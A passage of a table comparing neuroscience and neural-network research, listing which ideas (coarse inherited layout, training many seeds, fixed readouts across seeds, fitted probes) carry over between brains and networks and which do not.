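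| Inherited coarse layout | Brains to networks | The idea of reserving a region for a kind of information | The assumption that ordinary network layers already have such regions |
| Training many seeds | Networks to brains | A way to study how much variation chance can produce when design and data stay the same | An estimate of how much chance contributes to differences between people |
| Failure of fixed readouts across seeds | Networks to brains | A reason to doubt that genomes wire circuits to particular neurons for learned concepts | A reason to rule out a coarse address combined with learning |
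| Probes fitted on labeled examples | Networks to brains | Evidence that a simple learned readout can find a concept wherever it forms | The developer's ability to wait, record every unit and refit |
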